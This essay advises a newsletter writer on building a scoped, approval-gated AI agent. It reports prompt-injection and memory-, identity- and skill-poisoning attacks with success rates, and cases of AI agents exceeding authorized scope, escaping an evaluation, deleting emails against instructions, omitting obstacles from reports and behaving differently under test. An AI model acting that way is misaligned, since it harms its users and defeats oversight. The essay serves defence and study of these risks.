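OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, suggests that a model can become more capable without becoming more predictable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a model that was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. In tests it also continued without asking the user for permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. OpenAI calls the permission problem one of "scope authorization", which refers to the limits of the task, not the permissions of an account connection.

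OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Persistence and overreach could be related, because a broken link and a missing permission both keep an agent from finishing a task. A persistent agent should look for a way around the broken link but stop at the missing permission.

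The public evidence about GPT-6.1 is limited. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't say which ones.

OpenAI's other recent models don't follow a simple pattern. In OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. After its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorized target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when tested without the released product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, did so in none.

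OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorized transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office settings, a result more relevant to the writer.

OpenAI designed those tests and sells the model. In simulations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, however, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Those cybersecurity scenarios are very different from newsletter outreach, but they show that a model that scores zero on one test can still overreach elsewhere.

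Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), puts the model close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but says it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The blogger thezvi quotes that passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, along with another saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in everyday use.

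Across companies, whether more capable models are more predictable depends on whether "predictable" means behaving consistently or following rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve the same task. But the newest leading models broke the rules of the customer service simulation much less often, and each company's most capable models broke them least.

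There is decent evidence that extra capability doesn't make a model more consistent, and may make it less so. Overreach has increased in some releases and decreased in others, probably more because of how the company trained each version than how capable it is. The writer can't use a capability score to predict how much a model will overreach.

### Four choices and their costs

The writer can't retrain a model, but she can decide how much of the work it steers.

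The biggest choice is between a fixed sequence of steps and an open-ended goal. In a fixed sequence, an ordinary program decides what happens next and calls the model only where the work needs language. For example, the program opens the forty pages, the model summarises each one, and the program saves the notes. (A skill isn't a fixed sequence, because the model still chooses the tool calls.) A fixed sequence can go wrong in fewer ways, and she can see which step failed. But it takes time to build, and it breaks when a podcast replaces its email address with a contact form. An open-ended agent might fill in the form, or it might write to the host's personal account.

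Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while agents can fail in more ways on GAIA's open-ended tasks. They add that differences in difficulty or testing method could also explain the gap, so this is only weak support for fixed sequences.

She can also have the agent work on a schedule or let it decide when to start. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive than a typical chatbot, and the reviewer Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, calls this its defining feature. Muse found an important message he had missed, and he helped edit the reply before it went out. He could not have scheduled that reply, because he had overlooked the message. A schedule makes failures easier to notice. If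 the notes usually arrive by half past seven and today they haven't, the writer knows that something is wrong, whereas an agent that writes only when it finds something can stop working for a week before she notices. The drawback of a schedule is that news published at eight in the morning waits until the next day.

More tools let the agent finish more jobs without her. Without access to her calendar, for example, it can't offer a podcast host a recording date. But each tool adds combinations she may not have thought about, such as reading private mail and then publishing a post. Five tools make 20 ordered pairs, and fifty make 2,450. Rabanser and colleagues used one set of tools per benchmark, so their results can't show how much consistency she would lose by adding more.

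The last choice is whether to keep a fixed model version or accept updates automatically. If she keeps one version, her tally of past errors predicts next week's errors better. But she also misses improvements, such as the greater resistance to prompt injection that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. Even a fixed version doesn't always do the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues turned the models' randomness setting to zero wherever they could, and results still varied between runs, for reasons such as rounding and server load.

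As a compromise, the writer can save some typical outreach tasks and run them on the new version, with sending turned off, before switching. Eight clean runs would be weak evidence, since an agent with a 90 percent success rate would complete eight in a row 43 percent of the time. She would need 29 clean runs in a row to be 95 percent confident that the success rate is above 90 percent.

### The newsletter agent

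Her own settings differ from job to job:

| Work | Steps | Start | Tools | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the 40 sources | Fixed | Daily at seven | Open listed pages, save notes | Automatic updates |
| Look for podcasts and sponsors | Open-ended | Weekly, or when the agent finds a lead | Search the web, save notes | Automatic updates |
| Draft social posts | Fixed, but the model picks the story | Weekday mornings | Read notes, save drafts | Automatic updates |
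| Send outreach emails | Fixed | Tuesdays at ten, when she is at her desk | Read the approved list, send approved emails | Fixed until retested |
| Manage advertising | Fixed | Once a day | Read results, pause an advertisement, propose a budget | Fixed until retested |

The podcast search gets the strongest model she can afford and the most freedom. Inconsistency can even help, because two runs that take different routes may find different shows. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that users can leave consistency of method out of the score for open-ended creative work.

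The program gets almost no freedom when sending emails. By Tuesday at ten the list and the texts exist, so it only has to show her each email, send the ones she approves, and record what it sent. A stronger model would add little at this stage. It is more useful earlier, when the agent has to work out what a particular host might want to talk about.

An ordinary program should do the arithmetic for advertising. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model in the τ-bench tests. A program that adds up the day's spending gets the same total every time. The model can still read the results and suggest which advertisement to pause.

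This arrangement takes her longer to set up than one open-ended instruction to grow the newsletter. If she can't write the programs herself, she can have a coding agent write them once and test them before they use a real account. When a podcast changes its website, the outreach program may skip that show until she fixes the program. It might miss a few emails a month this way, but she can still send those by hand.

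## Giving the agent access to accounts

The newsletter agent's tools do nothing until the writer connects them to accounts. The quickest way would be to install the agent on her laptop and let it use everything she is signed in to. The agent could then do almost anything she can do there, from reading her tax returns to emailing all 4,000 subscribers.

Access problems are also what OpenClaw users report most often. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and the security-labeled issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. They kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern, and identified 521 weaknesses in them. Access problems, such as weak logins and agents with more permissions than they needed, made up 35.3 percent, exposure of private data 18.4 percent, and injection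 16.7 percent. Akhond and colleagues didn't check whether an attacker could exploit each reported weakness, so the figures don't show how likely a break-in is, but they do suggest that access is a good place to start.

She sets up the machine first, then the accounts on it. She then decides what the agent can do in each one, how it signs in, how much it can spend, and when its access ends.

### A separate machine

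An agent on the writer's laptop can reach her documents, her browser's saved logins and her subscriber list. On a separate computer, or one she rents in the cloud, it can reach only what she has put there. If a bad instruction or a faulty skill deletes every file there, she loses only some research notes. But she has to pay for and update a second machine, and copy across any file the agent needs.

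Muse and Dots already come with a separate machine in the cloud, but users can also connect them to their own computers. A Dot can control the user's PC if the user links the two, Engadget reports. The columnist Jason Aten installed Muse's Mac app and found that the agent could read all his text messages, although he was sure he had refused it access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing, implying that Aten had done so, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. In either case, the app could sync the messages only because they were on his computer.

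A separate machine can still contact any website unless a filter stops it. The morning reading needs only forty sites, so the writer can block all the others for that job. A hidden instruction to send something to a stranger's server would fail, but she has to add each new source by hand. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, only Nvidia's NemoClaw fully filters network traffic, and OpenClaw has no such filter. NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Pirch and colleagues add that a filter has to cover every channel, because an attacker who can't use the browser may be able to use email or a messaging app.

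### Whose accounts the agent uses

If the writer connects her own mailbox, the agent can use her contacts and her correspondence with sponsors, but it can also read the password resets her other services send there. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of Descope, warns that an agent with inbox access could reset the owner's banking and shopping passwords. Descope sells identity security, but anyone can confirm the point by clicking "forgot password". The writer can avoid this risk by giving the agent its own address and not using that address to recover any other account.

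Muse and Dots do much of their work through the user's accounts. On 8 October 2026 Google announced a workplace agent, called Gemini, that can use either the user's accounts or its own. In *Gemini at Work 2026*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian (2026), describes it working directly inside a person's Gmail, Drive and Calendar. It can also join a team, for example as a project manager or a finance analyst (CBS News, *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*, 2026). A company can then give it its own email address, calendar and Drive storage (TechRadar, *Google reveals Gemini Agents*).

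| Agent | Where it runs | Whose accounts it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta's cloud, with an optional Mac app | The user's |
| Dots | OpenAI's cloud, with an optional link to the user's PC | The user's connected apps and saved logins |
| Gemini as a personal assistant | Google's cloud | The user's |
| Gemini as a team member | Google's cloud | Its own |

An agent with its own account starts with no access and gains only what people share with it. StartupCafe's *Google Cloud lansează un agent Gemini AI pentru muncă* (2026), which draws on Google's press release, describes Gemini's team accounts this way. A Dot starts with whatever its user has already connected to ChatGPT, which may be more than the user remembers. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends reviewing those connections before adding more.

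Separate accounts also make it easier to see who did what. Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm* reports that Google records a team agent's actions under the agent's name rather than an employee's. If the writer's agent used her mailbox, she would have to work out from the Sent folder which emails were hers. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* also lists "agent identity" among the measures for the agents OpenAI runs itself.

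The main drawback of giving the agent its own accounts is the extra work. The writer has to share every document the agent needs, and some services charge for a second user. A podcast host may also ignore an email from an address with no history. If a longtime sponsor emails the writer, she should probably reply from her own account.

A separate account wouldn't prevent every embarrassment either. The YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse to sell items on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb had ticked "allow always" for a message containing the address, expecting the agent to check with him again. A seller has to give buyers a pickup address at some point, so the agent could have made the same mistake from its own account.

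Google was still testing its agent privately in October and planned to offer it first to companies on certain Workspace plans. The writer can open an ordinary second email account for her agent today, without waiting for Google's release.

### Scopes, passwords, caps and expiry dates

Each account should give the agent only the access it needs to do its job. One Reddit user in Akhond and colleagues' study, who runs a coding agent, recommends giving it a key that only lets it propose changes to a project. The person in charge must then accept each change before it takes effect, and the agent can't skip that step even if it is instructed to.

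Services don't always offer a permission that matches a delegation level. In Gmail, for example, the permission that lets outside software create drafts also lets it send mail. The writer can get around this by having the agent save drafts as text files and giving permission to send only to the small program that sends approved emails on Tuesdays. Pirch and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which sensitive operations go through narrow interfaces that check each request. The program takes time to build, and it must keep its key where the agent can't read it, such as under a separate user account on the machine.

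A website login usually has no scope, so an agent that signs in with a password can do whatever the site lets that user do. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains how signing in works for Dots, which gained the feature on 2 December. The Dot asks to sign in, the user checks the site's address and approves a saved login, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says the model never receives the password when the user uses the password manager 1Password.

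A credential store prevents one kind of theft, because the model can't paste a password into an email or a web form if the password was never in its text. OpenClaw users have complained that their software keeps logins and keys in plain text files, where an agent may read them while looking for something else. But a credential store doesn't control what happens after the agent signs in. Bhargava worries about agents that get a password through a vault and then have unrestricted access. The writer should use a scoped connection where there is one, and save logins only for accounts that belong to the agent. She can also use a Dot's cloud browser settings to limit which sites it may open. Sessions expire, which is inconvenient if it happens at seven in the morning while she is asleep.

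Spending caps, like other limits, work best when they are set outside the agent's instructions. A prepaid card loaded with 20 dollars will decline charges beyond that amount, provided it doesn't refill automatically. The user also has to check for other ways the agent could pay. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, need the user's approval and a fingerprint or face scan, but Tom's Guide points out that a Dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites. Deleting those saved cards prevents the agent from using them.

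The model costs money to run, so it needs a cap too. In one report that Akhond and colleagues quote, an agent kept repeating a failed step while its user slept and used about two million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) in six hours. A cap would have stopped it early, but it could also stop useful work, such as an advertisement that is selling well.

The last setting is an expiry date. Many connections stay open until somebody removes them, including those for jobs that ended long ago. If a service has no expiry setting, the writer can put a reminder in her calendar. (How to revoke access in a hurry is part of stopping the agent.) If the most an agent can spend in a day is $c$ dollars and its access lasts $T$ days, the largest possible loss is

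$$L_{\max} = cT.$$

If the agent can spend 20 dollars a day from 1 January to 31 March, the most she can lose is 1,800 dollars. Checking the account every Sunday and stopping anything strange reduces that to 140 dollars. Renewing access every three months takes a few minutes for each account, and the agent stops working if she forgets.

### One message can be enough

Narrow access matters more when an agent reads text written by strangers. Suppose the writer lets a single agent read and send her email. A stranger sends a message that looks like a sponsorship enquiry but also contains instructions to collect her contracts with other sponsors and forward them. The attacker doesn't need her password or a flaw in the mail software, because the agent already has permission for every step.

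The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. An email account that the agent can send from meets all three, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone, and can send data out. An agent can also leak data by opening a web page, because the address it requests can contain the stolen data.

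Willison has acknowledged that the warning covers only stolen data. An attacker could make an agent pause all the writer's advertisements without learning anything about her. A more practical objection, and a fair one, is that the three abilities make a personal assistant useful, though this doesn't make combining them any safer. An agent that can't read incoming mail, see private information or send anything is of little help with correspondence.

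In October 2025 Meta turned the idea into a design rule, in *Agents Rule of Two*. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or they have to pass another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as pausing an advertisement.

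Willison objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. An agent that reads web pages and can publish to the writer's social account has no private data to leak, but a hostile page could make it post something libellous. Meta presents its rule as an addition to other protections and acknowledges that a user may approve a bad action without reading it. The rule also doesn't distinguish small risks from large ones, since access to a prepaid card and access to a bank account both count as access to a sensitive system.

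The rule is harder to apply to an always-on agent because one session can pass text to another. The writer's morning run reads forty web pages and has no private data. The outreach run reads no web pages, but it uses notes from the morning run, which could include a sentence planted on one of those pages. Each run satisfies the rule, but together they have more of the properties than either has alone. She can reduce the risk by having the morning run save only fixed items, such as a title, a link and a short summary, but the summary could still carry planted instructions because it is based on someone else's page.

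The rule is still useful for dividing the work. Her podcast search reads the open web, so it gets no private files. The run that reads replies from hosts can't open websites or send mail. The advertising run can pause ads, so it reads figures from the ad account but not strangers' comments on the ads. She gives up the convenience of one agent that has all the information and can answer a host in a single step.

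### How an injection outlives its session

When a run ends, the software usually drops the web pages the agent read. Memory and skill descriptions remain, and a sentence planted in either can reappear in later runs. By then it looks like a note about the writer's habits, and there may be no sign that it came from a stranger's web page.

The damage may also spread further when several apps share one memory. Gemini has the same memory and skills in Gmail, Drive, Docs and Google's other work apps, which Kurian presents as an advantage. A false memory would presumably be available in all of those apps too.

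Skills can be more dangerous because some include programs. The model reads a skill's description as text and can reject a strange instruction in it, but it may run the attached program without checking its code. Pirch and colleagues note that marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) measured how well such attacks work on a live OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on a Mac Mini with a real Gmail account, files, and the payment service Stripe in test mode, so no money moved. The researchers designed twelve harmful outcomes. Six were leaks, such as sending out a passport scan or customer records, and six were actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds or permanently deleting email. They first planted false or malicious content in the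 agent's memory, its identity files (which describe the agent, its owner and its rules) or its skills. Later, nearly always in a new session, they sent a request that could trigger the harm. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. They ran 88 test cases five times on each of four models.

With nothing planted, the models carried out the harmful action in 24.6 percent of runs on average. The average rose to 74.4 percent with false memories, 64.3 percent with altered identity files and 68.3 percent with malicious skills. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10 percent to between 33.1 and 55.4 percent.

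False memories make an unusual request look routine. The agent initially asked before issuing a batch of refunds, but it issued them without asking after the team planted a record of regular refunds in its memory. Altered identity files change whom the agent trusts, for example by listing an attacker's address as the owner's backup location. An owner can check a false refund history against the payment records, but she has no outside record of whom she trusts.

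Once content was in long-term memory, the models acted on it in 91 percent of runs on average, compared with 70 percent for the same kind of content earlier in the current session. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 80 and 40 percent.

Stronger models were much better at ignoring harmful instructions in a skill's description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 75 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 3.3 percent. When the harmful part was in an attached program, both models ran it every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes read the program first and refused, but it still ran it in 77.1 percent of cases. Using a stronger model therefore doesn't make it safe to install a skill from a stranger.

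The study shows well how much harm can follow once false content is in an agent's memory, but the writer can't use its rates to estimate how often a hostile web page would fool her agent. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand and sent their prompts through Telegram, a channel that owners use to instruct OpenClaw. An agent would probably save a note from its owner more readily than one from a web page. The models tested also date from early 2026, and OpenAI reports better resistance to prompt injection in GPT-6 Astra.

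### What the defences stopped

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model on which the attacks succeeded most often. The first added safety facts to the agent's memory, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to its instructions, such as confirming before acting on outside services. The third added a skill with a checklist to complete before any consequential action, which included checking whether the owner had clearly requested that action. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent still took the harmful action.

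| Defence | Nothing planted | False memories | Altered identity files | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Safety rules in instructions | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| Checklist installed but not loaded | 16.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| Checklist loaded at the start | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The checklist worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it, even before sensitive actions. None of the three did much against malicious skills, because a program attached to a skill runs without going through the model's reasoning.

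The study doesn't report how much ordinary work these three defences delayed or blocked. It does for a fourth, an instruction to the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval before saving it. With this instruction, the share of attacks that got into the files fell from 87 to 5 percent, averaged over the four models, but the share of legitimate updates saved also fell, from 100 to about 6 percent.

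Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence almost stops an agent from learning. That seems a little too pessimistic for a user who answers the requests, since she could approve the legitimate updates. Doing so would take time, and she would have to recognise the false ones. The writer's agent may save two or three notes a week about her preferences, which she can easily read, but fifty a day would be much harder to check.

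In the Reddit comments that Akhond and colleagues collected, users tended to suggest limits outside the model. Of 543 suggestions, 27 percent were to give the agent less access, 17 percent to isolate it, and 12 percent to be careful with skills and plugins. Credential storage, human approval and network limits accounted for 10 percent each. Nobody tested these suggestions, so their popularity isn't evidence that they work.

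Neither study measured the effect of separate accounts, narrow scopes or caps, but Wang and colleagues' twelve outcomes give a rough idea of it. The writer's agent has no access to a payment service, which rules out the refunds, the cancelled subscriptions and the leak of customer records. Her medical records, passport scan and confidential mail are not on its machine. It can't send or delete email, so it can't grant a stranger access to her accounts, end a contract in her name or empty a mailbox. These limits prevent nine of the twelve outcomes, whatever is in the agent's memory. A credential store that the agent can't read should prevent a tenth, the theft of keys. The other two outcomes are the deletion of the agent's own files and a leak of its location, which is a data centre if the machine is rented.

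### Access for the newsletter agent

The writer's connections all expire on 31 March. She herself writes the few skills the agent needs, which takes longer than downloading them. Runs that read strangers' text can save notes but can't change the agent's standing instructions or skills.

| Account | Scope | Cap | Worst single compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, for the 40 sources | Open the listed sites, save notes | 40 pages a day | False notes |
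| Web, for podcast and sponsor searches | Open public pages, save notes; no private files | Monthly limit on model use | False notes and a wasted month's allowance |
| Agent's mailbox | Read replies, save suggested answers as text | No sending | A misleading draft |
| Outreach program | Send emails she has approved | 50 emails a week | 50 bad emails under her name |
| Social account | Save drafts; a program publishes approved posts | 5 posts a week | 5 bad posts that anyone can see |
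| Advertising account | Read results, pause advertisements, propose budgets | Prepaid 20 dollars a day | All advertisements paused, or 140 dollars wasted in a week |
| Subscriber complaints | Read one complaint she forwards, save a draft | No sending | A misleading draft |
| Her own mailbox, bank and subscriber list | None | None needed | Nothing through the agent |

The caps on emails and posts are weaker than the cap on advertising. Her own programs count the emails and posts, so a thief with a program's key could ignore the count and send as many as the service allows. The advertising money is prepaid, so a thief with that key could still spend only 20 dollars a day. So she keeps the email and posting keys off the agent's machine and runs those programs on her laptop, which is already on when she approves the emails.

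The false notes are harder to contain. A planted line about a podcast can end up in an outreach draft that looks normal, and no scope or cap will catch it. For each show, the agent has to save a link to the page where it found the facts, and she opens the link before she approves the first email to that host.

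## Setting rules for approval

The writer wants to approve every outreach email before it goes out. She can put that rule in the agent's instructions or build the outreach program so that it blocks any email she hasn't approved, and she usually wouldn't notice a difference.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, relied on an instruction to keep OpenClaw from acting without her approval. After it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, she connected it to her larger main inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots she posted of her messages telling it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to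 the Mac mini that hosted it.

Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction (the condensing of older text), according to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*. The agent could still delete mail afterwards. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* adds that the agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is also text that another compaction could remove. Both the story and the diagnosis come from Yue's own posts, which Fortune (2026) and other outlets quoted.

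Users of coding agents have reported similar failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects some of their complaints, including one that Claude Code dropped a project's written rules as a long session filled up. An agent can also break a rule without any sign that it has lost the text. In another case from the same paper, Claude Code kept editing infrastructure files despite more than thirty pages of rules and a skill that required it to get permission first.

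Yue's limit was only an instruction to the model, and an instruction works only while the model has the text and follows it. An enforced limit is a check in the software between the model and the account. If Yue's mail connection hadn't allowed deletion, or if the software had held each deletion until she approved it, she wouldn't have lost any mail because of the compaction.

Written instructions are still useful for limits that no setting can enforce. Tom's Guide suggests telling a Dot not to make commitments on its user's behalf, which mail services have no setting to prevent, and telling it that approval of one message doesn't extend to the next. The writer should include instructions like these but expect them to fail occasionally.

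The writer can test whether the software enforces her approval rule or the model is only choosing to follow it. Weeks of good behaviour by an agent couldn't have shown Yue the difference. To run the test, the writer can order the agent to email her own second address without asking. If the email arrives, nothing enforces the rule. If it doesn't, she should check the action log to see whether the software blocked the call or the model never made it.

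### Three ways to decide

Software can enforce approval in three main ways, and many products combine them.

The simplest rule is to require the user's permission for every action. If the user denies an action, the model receives the refusal as text and chooses another step. Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers couldn't start a long task and walk away, so some turned the checks off.

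With a *standing rule*, the user decides in advance whether the software should allow, block or ask about every action of one kind. When the agent makes a tool call, the software identifies the kind of action and applies the rule. OpenAI's Dots have a version of this called Custom Rules. In the ChatGPT app, the user chooses which actions a Dot can perform independently, which need manual approval and which are blocked, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that neither Custom Rules nor the Dot itself can loosen the read-only limits on its unprompted research.

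A standing rule depends on the software sorting actions into the right kinds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model sorts tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. When Yan simulated a rule blocking one kind of action, the prototype failed to stop 14 percent of the tools of that kind, or 11 percent if it asked the user whenever the model was unsure. The prototype also classifies tools rather than individual calls, so it can't tell a harmless use of a general tool from a harmful one. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The writer avoids most of this problem because each of her small programs does only one kind of thing.

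An *automatic reviewer* is a separate model that checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for coding agents, which works in five steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them and restore earlier versions.
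3. For anything else, the reviewer makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If it would block the action, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. The software returns a blocked action to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops and asks the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the pages and files the agent has read, which could contain injected instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the extra reasoning in step 4 cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but raised the share of overreach that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

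Automatic reviewers are now available to non-programmers too. Anthropic announced in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI also lists automatic review among the measures for the persistent agents it runs itself.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan tested all three designs in August 2026 on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant for one simulated day, which involved sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing some travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

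- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding 12 dollars of travel insurance
- buying a 25-dollar lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages

The screen described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. One group of 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Another 44 had an automatic reviewer, a model that had sorted the actions before the study. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set their own standing rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.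 Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Prompts for every action | Automatic reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval prompts for every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and the automatic reviewer was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

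The standing rules did badly mainly because they usually left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Across the group, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. The rules blocked 31 of these and allowed 15. The other 199 triggered a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them, or two thirds. The group that saw a prompt for every action approved only about 40 percent of the same overreach.

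Part of that difference may be because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the 39.6 percent includes everything their rules blocked. Yan's data don't show why these participants approved more. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, although all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

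The broad categories probably explain some of the "ask" rules. Allowing all spending would have let the agent buy the lounge pass, and blocking it would have stopped the airport ride. However, both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, and 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up that day. Before the simulation, Yan had also asked everyone about similar examples. When participants later got a prompt about a type of overreach they had said should never happen, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

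The automatic reviewer's 53.9 percent also reflects human decisions. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who let nearly half of them through. If the software had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions: the airport ride, moving a promotional email to the trash, and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

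Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, and someone offered travel insurance may decide to buy it. The percentages measure how much unrequested action users approved under each design, not how often they chose badly. Access to bank transactions and private messages is harder to excuse, because the assistant didn't need them for anything the user had asked it to do.

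The study has other limits. It was a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at risk, and Yan was the only author. Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. The result was similar without these later recruits, but that left only 16 people in the group. The four rules tested were very broad, so more specific ones might work better. The study still gives good reason to doubt that an "ask" rule is a safe middle option.

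### Attention during coding

Anthropic has far more data, all of it from coding agents. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may find it easier to judge a plan than a single command, or plans may need changing more often.

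In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

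The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. It separately examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain some of the gap.

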